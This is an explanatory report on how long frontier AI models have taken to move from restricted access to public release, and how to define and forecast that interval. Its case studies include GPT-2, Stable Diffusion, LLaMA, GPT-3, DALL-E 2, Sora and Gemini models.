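# From restricted access to public release: how long frontier AI models have taken, and how to forecast it

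## How the interval between restricted access and public release is defined

Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable models of their day) sometimes give a new model first to government testers, security researchers or a few dozen partner firms, then release it to the public weeks or months later, often after changing it. Some models never reach the public. The practice became publicly controversial in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2, and other developers have since done the same with their own models.

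Forecasters usually want to know when everyone will be able to use a strong model that its developer has announced for selected users only. Giving an answer in days requires a start date, an end date, and a rule for deciding whether the publicly released model is the same one the developer announced. Two people with the same facts can reach answers months apart if they settle these points differently.

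Restricted access is a period in which a model is available outside its developer, but only to people chosen by the developer or a government. Public release is the first day on which anyone in the supported countries can use the model, free or paid, without individual approval. The release interval is the number of days from the start of restricted access to public release.

### Hosted models, weights and the range of release options

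A model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights, and code to run them, can run the model without the developer. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the computers of the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests through a chat page or an API (an interface through which other programs call the model). The host can monitor users and block their access. Toby Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A developer that publishes the weights cannot monitor or block people who run them on their own computers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists the developer's inability to decommission a model after releasing its weights as a separate source of risk.

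Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and offering it as a free download. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, looked at the generative systems that developers had publicised from 2018 to 2022 and distinguished six ordered levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
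| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | The system in instalments over a set period | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Inputs and outputs through the developer's own interface | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Calls from other programs, sometimes with further training on the user's data | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, though some components (such as training data) may be missing | Meta's OPT-175B |
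| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM |

The release interval measures a change in who can use a model, not movement along this scale. Solaiman treats the choice between "gated" and "public" access as separate from the choice between hosting, an API and a download. If a model is available through an API to forty firms in January and through the same API to everybody in April, it has gone from restricted access to public release without changing level. Gating works better at some levels than at others. A host can refuse a login, but an approved user can pass a downloaded file on to someone else, and a fully open system has no gate by definition.

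Solaiman's scale also assumes that the developer controls access. *MAIAM* points out that Shevlane's structured access makes the same assumption, and proposes a scheme in which regulators administer the tiers of access instead. The definition of restricted access above covers both arrangements, because in both, someone other than the prospective user decides who gets access.

### What "staged release" has meant

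"Staged release" is the usual term for gradually opening access to a model, but it is too vague to use for measurement. In 2019, OpenAI used it to mean publishing increasingly large versions of GPT-2, ending with the full model. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. MIT Technology Review explained the term the same way at the time. OpenAI also worked with outside research partners, but its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists this separately from staged release, as "partnership-based model sharing".

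So the stages of 2019 were different models, and anyone could download each one as it appeared. What the public waited for was size.

*Staged release*, a reference post on the forum LessWrong, says that the term no longer had a precise definition once developers mostly offered models through APIs. It roughly meant limiting access to a model at first and using that period to notice and fix problems. The post gives three forms this could take: releasing a weaker version first, admitting a small number of users first, or withholding some functions, such as fine-tuning or plug-ins. The second form is close to what OpenAI had called model sharing with partners, a practice that those who first used the term had kept separate from staged release.

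Later writers still use "staged release" in different ways. Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue for safety standards splits the common usage into two entries. In the first, a developer offers a model through an API, to trusted partners or to the public, and publishes the weights later if it is confident that the risk is minimal. In the second, a developer gives a small, selected group access to a hosted model and then widens the group. A person interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) used the term for a third sequence, from research papers to an API to the weights. Under that definition, a chatbot open to everyone would still be partway through its staged release if its weights were unpublished.

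None of these usages comes with a normal duration. Solaiman found no standard time frame, and noted only that serious research into a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. The LessWrong post expressed doubt that the delay did much good when a new model was only slightly better than the last, or when the developer already tested and monitored well, but predicted that it would matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. If so, intervals for earlier, harmless models may be a poor guide to intervals for dangerous ones, even where the label is the same.

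### The first day and the last day

The interval could start on any of three dates. Government institutes and hired evaluators may get a model first, often in confidence, and partner companies may get it next. The third date is the public announcement, which can come well before partners get access, on the same day, or after.

By default, the interval starts with the first announced outside access, which is the first day on which outsiders have the model and the developer or a government has said so publicly. An earlier confidential test does not change that date, even if a later document reveals when the test took place. Counting from the first tester's access is useful for measuring how long safety work takes, but it is of little use for forecasting, because people outside may not know on the day of the announcement when testing began, and may never find out. The announcement alone is not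 used as the start because a company can present a model long before any outsider has access to it.

The interval could end when paying subscribers get the model, when paying API customers get it, when free users get it, or when the weights become downloadable. By default, it ends at the first of these that does not require approval of individual users. A release can count as public even if the price is high. Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, the page of a betting contract on Claude Mythos (a model that its developer, Anthropic, first gave only to chosen organisations), likewise accepts an expensive subscription tier but excludes a closed beta. Access does not count as public if users must submit an application that staff read and may refuse, or if it comes through a trusted access programme, a standing scheme that gives verified users, such as security researchers, a model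 with fewer safeguards.

By default, this report measures the interval until the waiting list is gone, because someone who joins a list today and hears back in three weeks cannot use the model today. Polymarket, a prediction market on which people trade contracts about future events, is less strict. According to the copy of its rules on Struct, it accepts an open beta or a rolling waiting list that anyone can join, so a contract can pay out before the interval has ended.

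*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, the ability to use it, which takes money, equipment and skill. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but by the paper's calculation, running it locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, costing at least $200,000 before the cost of servers. The release interval tracks availability and ignores cost because a forecaster is trying to date the decision to open the model.

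If someone leaks a model's weights, anyone can get the model, but the developer has not decided to release it. A leak is therefore dated separately and does not end the interval. Public release means the first day of open access, even if the developer later withdraws a hosted model. Solaiman reports, for example, that Meta withdrew the public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days.

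### Three readings of "the same model"

Even when the dates are clear, it may be unclear whether the publicly released model is the one people were waiting for. Most disputes would probably be about this.

Under the strictest definition, the interval ends when the public gets the same weights the selected users had, with no more restrictions on use. Outsiders can hardly check this for hosted models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text. That procedure may include one or more language models, with further processing before and after. Customers see only the output, so they must rely on the developer's word that the model is the one the selected users had.

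A looser reading accepts a safeguarded version, which is a public version of the restricted model with added filters or refusals for dangerous uses. Whether that is "the same model" depends partly on how the developer added the safeguards. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model from the system around it, which can include a user interface and a separate tool for moderating content. If the developer puts a stricter filter in front of unchanged weights, the public has the same model in a different system. If the developer trains the model further so that it refuses more, the weights change, and Solaiman describes the results of such training as new models. Both count as safeguarded versions here. A novelist or an accountant may not notice the difference from the restricted model, but a security researcher who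 wanted it for the blocked uses still can't use it for them.

The loosest definition accepts a successor of equal ability, whatever its name and weights. It suits the question of when the public will have this much capability from any of the developer's models. Equal ability is hard to judge, since a successor may match the restricted model on one test and fall short on another. One solution is to rely on the developer's own label. After Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, Polymarket listed a contract on the next "Mythos-class" model, and the copy on Orrery counts any model that has "Mythos" in its official name or that Anthropic officially describes as belonging to that class. The earlier contract on Struct instead accepted a model named Claude Mythos, or one that Anthropic or credible reporting confirmed to be the model described in a leak. Under the name criterion, a model called Claude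 Mythos 5 would have qualified whether or not it shared any weights with the leaked model.

An invented example shows how much the interval depends on the definition. A developer lets a government institute begin confidential testing of a model called Heron on 12 January. On 9 February, the developer announces Heron and gives forty companies access. The rest of the year goes as follows.

| Date | Event | Reading that it satisfies | Days from 9 February |
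|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Heron Lite, a cheaper model with the same test scores, opens to all paying subscribers | Successor of equal ability | 70 |
| 8 June | Heron opens to all paying subscribers, with a filter against writing cyberattacks | Safeguarded version | 119 |
| 26 October | The developer removes the filter for everyone | Identical model | 259 |

The same launch has produced intervals of 70, 119 and 259 days, each correct under its own reading. Counting from the institute's first test adds 28 days to each. If free users get the filtered Heron on 30 June, counting only free access raises the middle figure to 141. If the developer had never removed the filter, the strictest reading would have no end date, and Heron would be a censored case, meaning that its interval is known only to exceed the time elapsed. An interval is close to meaningless unless its reading is stated, because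 the difference between 70 days under one reading and 259 under another would reflect the definitions more than the developers.

### Cases outside the count

Some models have no release interval because restricted access never began. Developers have often published a paper or samples without letting anyone outside try the model. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives Google's Chinchilla and Meta's Make-A-Video as examples. Models that only the developer's own staff use also have no interval, and outsiders may not know that some of them exist. If the developer later gives outside testers access and says so publicly, the interval starts when they get access, not on the date of the paper.

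This report also excludes models that were public from the first day. Including them with an interval of zero would sharply lower the average, which would then measure how soon any new model reaches the public. The forecaster already knows that the model in question started out restricted. A model that evaluators tested confidentially before a general launch counts as public from the first day, unless someone announced the testing while it was under way.

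The record includes models that are still restricted, because counting only completed waits would make the interval look shorter than it is. Including them does not correct a subtler bias. A developer that expects to restrict a model for a very long time may choose not to show it to anyone, and that model never enters the record.

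## Model weights released in stages: GPT-2, Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

In the earliest cases in the record, developers let outsiders download the model weights. OpenAI did this with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, Stability AI with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and Meta with its language model LLaMA in 2023. These releases were irreversible because a developer cannot withdraw files that others have already downloaded.

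Restricting weights is also harder because a single recipient can end the restriction by passing the file on. Solaiman considers such gating technically unreliable because researchers share things within their circles, though she thinks it still makes sharing harder. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of passing the file on, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented *p* of 0.5%, the chance is about 2% for four recipients and about 92% for 500. This shows why a developer can share weights with a few partners for months and still lose control of them within days of opening applications to researchers in general.

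### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). On subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit, the model produced reasonable passages about half the time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists OpenAI's worries: misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, and automated spam and phishing. The company published only the smallest version. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the full model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk. It gave no release date for the full model and planned a further public discussion in six months.

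| Parameters | First published count | Released in 2019 | Days after 14 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 117 million | 14 February | 0 |
| 355 million | 345 million | Early May | 76–80 |
| 774 million | 762 million | 20 August | 187 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 5 November | 264 |

The table has two columns of parameter counts for the same models because OpenAI revised its figures during the year. OpenAI's May update mentions a conference "next week" that opened on 6 May, so the second release came between 1 and 5 May. OpenAI announced the third release in *GPT-2* (2019), dated 20 August. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the last release on 5 November, the day it happened.

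The usual figure of nine months (264 days) is correct, but it is measured from the announcement. OpenAI mentioned no outside users of the full model in its February post, and first said in the May update that it was sharing the two largest versions with partners in AI and security. Measured from this first announced outside access, the interval for the full model was 184 to 188 days.

Forecasts based on OpenAI's own statements about GPT-2 in 2019 would have been fairly accurate. The company promised a discussion in six months and published it six days late. In August, it said it planned to release the largest model in "a few months", unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It released the model 77 days later.

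### What OpenAI and its partners studied in between

Four institutions studied the unreleased GPT-2 model. Cornell University tested whether people believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied the statistical detection of generated text. OpenAI gave partners the model under contract, a secure interface for sampling from it, or both. The contract, which OpenAI summarised in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, barred partners from passing the model to anyone else and required a progress report every four weeks. It also gave OpenAI 30 days to review a manuscript for safety before submission and set no limit on the partner's liability. Each agreement took extensive negotiation, which limits how many partners a developer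 can take on this way.

The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, first had the model continue a real *New York Times* story from its opening paragraphs and picked the most readable results. In one group of readers, 72% judged such articles credible, against 83% for real ones. The researchers then replaced the human selection with a script that discarded obviously broken outputs, and asked readers to rate the articles' clarity, accuracy and believability. On the combined ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed errors and explained them away.

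OpenAI drew opposite lessons from this work at different times, both reasonable. In August, the results made it more cautious about releasing language models at all. In November, the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to release the last one. The 774-million model was already public by then, so withholding a slightly more convincing one would have protected little, but this doesn't show that the August release was harmless. A general weakness of staging by size is that worrying findings about one model can stop the release of the next, but only after the first is public.

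Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models produced text consistent enough to serve as propaganda. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that anyone outside the study was attempting it.

GPT-2's text was hard to detect reliably. A simple classifier based on word frequencies identified the smallest model's text with 88% accuracy and the largest model's with 74%, where guessing would give 50%. A better detector, built on a different language model called RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the full model, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it catches 95 of the 100 but wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 human posts. Only about one flag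 in six is then correct. The detector that the Middlebury group tested missed most text from the group's retrained models, but it almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flags on one account's posts gave grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI also monitored public forums and websites with a history of disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, but almost nobody acting on the ideas. The discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, so the publicity around withholding the model may have caused some of the interest that withholding it was meant to contain. The company acknowledged that it could not see what capable criminals or governments were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Most of the monitoring also took place while the public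 had only the smaller models, so it provides little evidence of what people would have done with the larger ones.

### The replicas

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most kept their largest models private. One team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built GROVER, a similar model for generating news articles. The team initially shared the largest version only with researchers who asked.

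Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. After discussions with other researchers, he decided not to. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports that the model was also far weaker than he had thought. On the LAMBADA test, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word that a model's prediction leaves open, so lower is better. Leahy had used at least as much computing hardware as OpenAI, but differences in the training set-up had ruined the result. He doubted that his model was as dangerous at generating text as even the smallest GPT-2. If he had published it, a count based on size alone would have wrongly put the end of OpenAI's lead in June.

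On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of the replica that mattered, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They had no earlier experience in language modelling and adapted the GROVER team's published training code. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the model's perplexities were similar to the original's on most datasets, and put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had provided. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2, and the GROVER team published its largest model, saying that comparable ones were already available.

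From the start, many academics thought that withholding GPT-2 was pointless. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, calling the model nothing special and suspecting that OpenAI wanted media attention. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that delay gave no security because so many people could copy GPT-2. They also argued that withholding such models hurt defenders, because the models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

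The second argument was weaker than it looked. The GROVER team had found that its own generator could detect generated news with 92% accuracy. OpenAI replied that publishing a generator also helps attackers, and that defences fail. OpenAI's later experiments supported a better reply. RoBERTa, which does not generate text, made a more accurate detector than a version of GPT-2 of the same size. Training the detector on text from the largest model helped most, and defenders already had such text because OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each version in May. Withholding the model did limit researchers who wanted to study the model itself, for instance by training it further.

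On the first argument, the dates suggest that the critics were right only about the end of the period. For 189 days after the announcement, nobody could download a comparable general-purpose model. Leahy's failure suggests that copying was harder than some critics claimed, and several groups that could have published chose to wait, which supports OpenAI's claim in August that coordination was "difficult, but possible". From 22 August anyone could download such a model, but OpenAI withheld its own for another 75 days. That further delay probably set a precedent but gave very little protection. In its final post, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August and said it had kept to its plan to give the community a complete test case of staged release. It also cited the small gain in credibility, the lack of strong evidence of misuse, and the usefulness of the weights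 for detection research. *Release Strategies* had conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described the model and published smaller ones.

It is harder to say whether the first 189 days prevented any harm. Jack Clark, who had worked on the release at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, looked back on it in 2024 in a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He still believed that well-founded forecasts of AI risks eventually come true, but thought people had a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for around $20. Withholding the model could therefore only have delayed access, although the $20 figure is not directly comparable with the $50,000 of 2019, because Willison did not give the model's size and the smallest GPT-2 is about a twelfth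 the size of the largest.

### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stability AI moved much faster with Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It began with a hosted test, then announced on 10 August 2022 that researchers could apply for the weights. Twelve days later, on 22 August, it published the weights for everyone. The public release included a filter for unsafe images, but users could switch it off because they ran the software on their own machines.

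Someone leaked the weights during this short period. Solaiman puts the leak 12 days after the first hosted release. If the count starts on 10 August, Stability AI's dates would put the leak on the day of the official release, so it would not have shortened the wait for the weights. But the hosted test was already running by 10 August, and counting from its start puts the leak shortly before the official release. In either case, the two were at most a few days apart. Solaiman may instead have mistaken the 12 days between Stability AI's two announcements for the time to the leak.

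Ordinary users of the hosted test received only pictures, so they cannot have leaked the file. The weights must have been stolen or passed on by someone who held them. Solaiman treats the leak as a lesson in preventing leaks during staged release. It matters less for dating the release, because Stability AI already intended to publish the weights and was close to doing so.

### LLaMA, February to July 2023

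Meta had no such plan when it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers who applied, case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Seven days later, on 3 March, a user of the forum 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them.

After the leak, Meta's approval process still controlled who had permission to use LLaMA, but no longer who could get it. A hobbyist could use the leaked copy at home with little risk, but a company that built a product on it would have breached Meta's licence. Companies had to wait for Llama 2, which Meta released for research and commercial use on 18 July 2023. Meta asked downloaders to register and accept a licence, which was a formality for nearly everyone except the very largest technology companies, which needed separate permission. On Meta's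 own tests, Llama 2 was at least as capable as the original LLaMA.

Llama 2 came out 144 days after researchers got access to LLaMA and 137 days after the leak. This sequence doesn't establish that the leak caused Meta to release Llama 2's weights publicly. Meta had published the weights of other models before, and developing Llama 2 would have taken months in any case. But the leak did give Meta less reason to restrict a successor of similar ability, because withholding its weights would have protected less than it would have in February.

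### What ended each restriction

The table counts from the first announced access to weights, except for GPT-2, where it counts from the announcement of sharing with partners. For Stable Diffusion, counting from the start of the hosted test would add some days.

| Model | Same weights, officially public | Safeguarded version | Successor of equal ability | Unofficial copy or replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
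| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 184–188 days | No separate version | No earlier successor | Replica after 109–113 days |
| Stable Diffusion | 12 days, with a removable filter | 12 days | No earlier successor | Leak within about 12 days |
| LLaMA | Never | Never | 144 days | Leak after 7 days |

OpenAI released GPT-2 according to its own plan. It had considered from the beginning that others might replicate the model, and in May it gave this as a reason for releasing the 355-million-parameter version, but it kept to its schedule when a good replica of the full model appeared. Stability AI also released Stable Diffusion according to plan, and the leak made a difference of only a few days. The LLaMA leak ended Meta's control of the weights, and the official release, months later, was of a different model. A forecaster in March 2023 who expected Meta to open LLaMA itself because it was already widely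 available would have been wrong.

Averaging the 12, 144 and 186 days would be meaningless, and a forecast for a hosted model should rely little on these cases. Approved users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so they can't leak them; someone would have to steal them from the host. Replication also puts less pressure on the developer when a model costs far more to train than the $50,000 that was enough for GPT-2. Without these pressures, a developer can keep a hosted model restricted for as long as it likes. But it can also open one sooner, with less evidence of safety, because it can later add filters, block abusive accounts or withdraw the model. OpenAI had none of these remedies for GPT-2 and earned nothing directly from downloads, whereas the developer of a hosted model can charge every new user from the day it opens.

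## Hosted models kept to testers or waiting lists, 2020–2025

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. On 11 June 2020 it gave chosen customers access to the model through an API, but did not release the weights. Everyone else had to join a waiting list, which stayed in place for 525 days. OpenAI, its partner GitHub and Google later limited access to other hosted models in similar ways.

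The table measures the time from the first announced outside access to the day the developer stopped approving users one by one. Copilot is GitHub's programming assistant, DALL-E 2 makes pictures and Sora makes videos. Gemini Ultra was the largest model in Google's first Gemini family. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Deep Think work through a problem at length before answering, and Voice Engine imitates a person's voice from a short recording.

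| Model or function | First outsiders | Start | Public release | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 API | Companies and researchers | 11 June 2020 | 18 November 2021 | 525 |
| GitHub Copilot | Programmers picked from a sign-up list | 29 June 2021 | 21 June 2022 | 357 |
| DALL-E 2 | About 200 artists, researchers and friends of the company | 6 April 2022 | 28 September 2022 | 175 |
| GPT-4 image input | Be My Eyes, a company serving blind people | 14 March 2023 | 25 September 2023 | 195 |
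| Gemini Ultra | Outside safety testers | 6 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 | 64 |
| Sora | Safety testers, artists and film-makers | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 |
| Voice Engine | Business partners | 29 March 2024 | None by the end of 2025 | Over 640 |
| o3 | Benchmark and safety testers | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Safety testers | 18 November 2025 | 4 December 2025 | 16 |

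The longest completed interval is more than thirty times the shortest. Before opening a hosted model, a developer needs enough computing capacity, a product that works well enough, and safeguards it trusts. If it works on all three at once, the release date depends on which is finished last. A developer can therefore give a true reason for waiting that isn't the one determining the date. Announcing the model earlier also lengthens the interval, even if the release date stays the same.

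### Filters built from testers' reports

OpenAI (2020) said it restricted GPT-3 to a private beta because of the risk of misuse, since it could not foresee everything people would do with the model. It used the beta to build controls and study harmful bias. Staff reviewed each customer's application before it could go live, and were most cautious about open-ended products that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt.

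OpenAI (2021) said better safeguards had allowed it to drop the waiting list, and listed a free content filter, monitoring for misuse, and new versions of GPT-3 that followed instructions more closely. Developers in supported countries could now sign up and experiment immediately, but OpenAI still had to approve their products before launch. The 525 days therefore measure the wait to try GPT-3, not the wait to launch a product built on it.

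Early reports did not suggest such a long wait. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described a free, two-month private beta. VentureBeat reported that the beta would be free for its first two months but did not say how long it would last. A forecast that the restriction would end after two months would have been wrong by about 15 months.

Removing the waiting list may also have widened access only modestly. By 22 September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API (OpenAI, 2020). When it removed the list 14 months later, tens of thousands of developers were already using its platform. If the two figures are similar, OpenAI had by then admitted about as many people as had applied in the first three months.

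On 6 April 2022, *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022) reported that OpenAI was sharing DALL-E 2 only with screened testers and described it as a research project. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*, the group had up to 400 members. Of these, 200 were OpenAI employees and 165 were "company friends", including board members, a few Microsoft employees and relatives of staff. OpenAI kept the group small so that people could review the pictures by hand.

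Six weeks later, the testers had made 3 million pictures. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that OpenAI's systems or users had flagged less than 0.05% of the pictures people downloaded or shared, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations. Even if people had downloaded or shared all 3 million, there would have been at most 1,500 flags and about 450 violations. By September, users were making 2 million pictures a day. At the same rates, reviewers would have faced up to 1,000 flags a day, so wider access depended on automatic filters.

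The safeguards changed in the meantime. In May, OpenAI was asking testers not to share realistic pictures of faces. On 20 July, it announced that it would invite a million people from the waiting list. By then, the system rejected uploads that contained realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). OpenAI had also changed how the system handled prompts such as "firefighter" that did not specify race or gender. OpenAI found in its own evaluation that, after this change, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. Joanne Jang, DALL-E's product manager, told Michigan Public (2022) that the company was still refining its content rules.

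GPT-4's image input gives the strongest evidence that testing changed what the public received. GPT-4 could answer questions about pictures when OpenAI announced it on 14 March 2023, but only Be My Eyes, a Danish company that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, could use that function. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried the company's GPT-4 tool between March and early August. More than a thousand other testers used image input over three months. OpenAI studied samples of their traffic from July and August to see how often people asked the model to identify someone, give medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs.

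OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that early versions readily made unfounded guesses about people in photographs, but the launch version refused to do so. It also refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person. Testers had complained about confident mistakes, such as reporting a dish that was not on the menu, and Be My Eyes found that these became rarer and less serious during the trial.

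Some safeguards conflicted with what the first users wanted. Blind testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, since sighted people get that information by looking. OpenAI began designing a way for the Be My Eyes tool to describe people without naming them, but sharply limited what ChatGPT would say about people. These limits made the version released in September less useful for describing faces.

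The 195-day figure also depends on which dates are used. Be My Eyes employees had begun testing in early February, according to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, so counting confidential access would add more than a month. In *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), OpenAI promised image input to paying users over the following two weeks, so some subscribers may have waited 209 days. According to Roboflow's *GPT-4 with Vision*, developers got image input through the API on 6 November, after 237 days. Microsoft had added image search based on GPT-4 to its Bing chatbot on 18 July, so the interval falls to 126 days if a partner's product counts as public release.

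### Computing capacity

Hosted models run on expensive processors, and a new model may attract more requests than the available machines can handle. The developer then has to ration access by price, a usage cap or a waiting list. OpenAI used all three for GPT-4. It offered the text model to paying subscribers with a cap, warning that it expected to be "severely capacity constrained", and put developers on a waiting list. OpenAI said in its launch post that it would admit them gradually "to balance capacity with demand". Millions of developers asked for access over the next four months.

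Capacity was also among GitHub's main reasons for restricting Copilot. In a forum thread, *How long are the Github Copilot wait times?*, a programmer who had waited three months asked when he would get access. A reply, apparently from GitHub, said that Copilot ran on "our state-of-the-art AI hardware" and that the company wanted to learn what running it at scale required. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot, an AI Pair Programmer, Is Coming to VS Code/Visual Studio* (2021) wrongly reported that testers needed such hardware themselves. The reply added that GitHub did not admit people in order of application because it wanted a varied group of testers, so how long someone had already waited was a poor guide to how much longer they would wait.

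Waiting lists rarely move at a steady speed. From 18 May 2022, OpenAI planned to admit up to 1,000 people a week to DALL-E 2, or about 9,000 by 20 July. It then decided to invite a million people within weeks, which would have taken about 19 years at the earlier rate.

OpenAI gave two explanations for this jump. Its announcements emphasised better filters, but the timeline in an archived copy of its September post (OpenAI, 2022) describes the July step as a beta "with pricing, which enabled onboarding over 1 million users". On 20 July OpenAI had begun selling credits at $15 for about 460 pictures, or roughly three cents each. Until then, every new user had added to its costs and paid nothing. By OpenAI's account, the expansion depended on charging users, though the filters may also have been necessary.

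(The archived copy is also the better source for dates. In another copy, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the timeline puts the first preview in March and the beta in June, a month too early in both cases, although the text above it says April.)

Copilot's restriction also ended on the day GitHub began to charge for it. GitHub (2022) set the price at $10 a month or $100 a year, with free use for students and maintainers of popular open-source projects. Silicon Republic's *GitHub’s code-writing AI is now available for all developers* (2022) reported that more than 1.2 million developers had used the preview by then. A service with that many testers has solved much of its capacity problem, so GitHub probably spent the last part of the 357 days working out a business model as much as adding computing capacity.

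Limited capacity can also make it unclear when an interval ended. OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users on 9 December 2024, but demand was so high that it paused new Sora accounts within hours, and some subscribers could not get access until days later. The 298 days in the table are counted to the 9 December release.

### Unfinished products and early announcements

GitHub (2021) introduced Copilot as an unfinished technical preview with a limited number of places. It initially worked in one code editor, though a later version of the preview page, GitHub's *Your AI pair programmer*, lists two more families of editors. It could take in only a few hundred lines of a program at a time and did not check whether its suggestions ran. In GitHub's test on Python functions, it produced a correct answer 43% of the time on the first try and 57% when it had ten attempts. GitHub said from the start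 that it would build a commercial version if the preview went well, so the time from preview to public release largely reflects product development.

OpenAI did even more development in the 298 days before Sora's public release. In February 2024, it showed the model and gave it to safety testers, who would look for harms, and to a small group of artists, designers and film-makers, who would say what would make it useful. In October, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of product, said the company had not yet released Sora because it needed to improve the model, prevent impersonation and other harms, and obtain more computing capacity. In December, the company released Sora Turbo, a much faster model than the February version. OpenAI could hardly have sold the February version widely even if it had considered that version safe.

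That November, a group of the artists used their access to Sora to put up a public web page that generated videos, in protest at what they saw as unpaid testing and publicity work. The page worked for a few hours. OpenAI shut off the access the same day, which Meta could not do after LLaMA leaked.

Google announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023 together with two smaller models that it released at once. Some outsiders, probably very few, already had access to Ultra. Google said that trusted external parties were testing it for harmful behaviour, and that selected customers, developers and partners would get it before a wider release early in the new year. Google opened Ultra to subscribers on 8 February 2024, 64 days after the announcement. The interval would be shorter if counted from the first customer's access, but Google did not announce that date. During the wait, Google continued to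 train the model on human feedback, so the public received a safeguarded version with different weights from the model first announced.

The shortest wait in the table, 16 days, was for Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends more computation on each answer. Google described it on 18 November 2025, the day it released Gemini 3 Pro, and promised it to subscribers of its most expensive plan "in the coming weeks". It wanted extra time for safety evaluations and comments from testers. Deep Think was close to a model that was already public, and the plan's high price limited how many people could add to the computing load.

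The length of the interval depends heavily on when the developer announces the model, as GPT-4's text model shows. OpenAI spent six months adjusting the model before saying anything official about it, then released it to subscribers on the day of the announcement, so the interval is zero. If OpenAI had announced GPT-4 at the start of those six months and given it to a few partners, as it later did with Sora, the same release date would have produced an interval of half a year.

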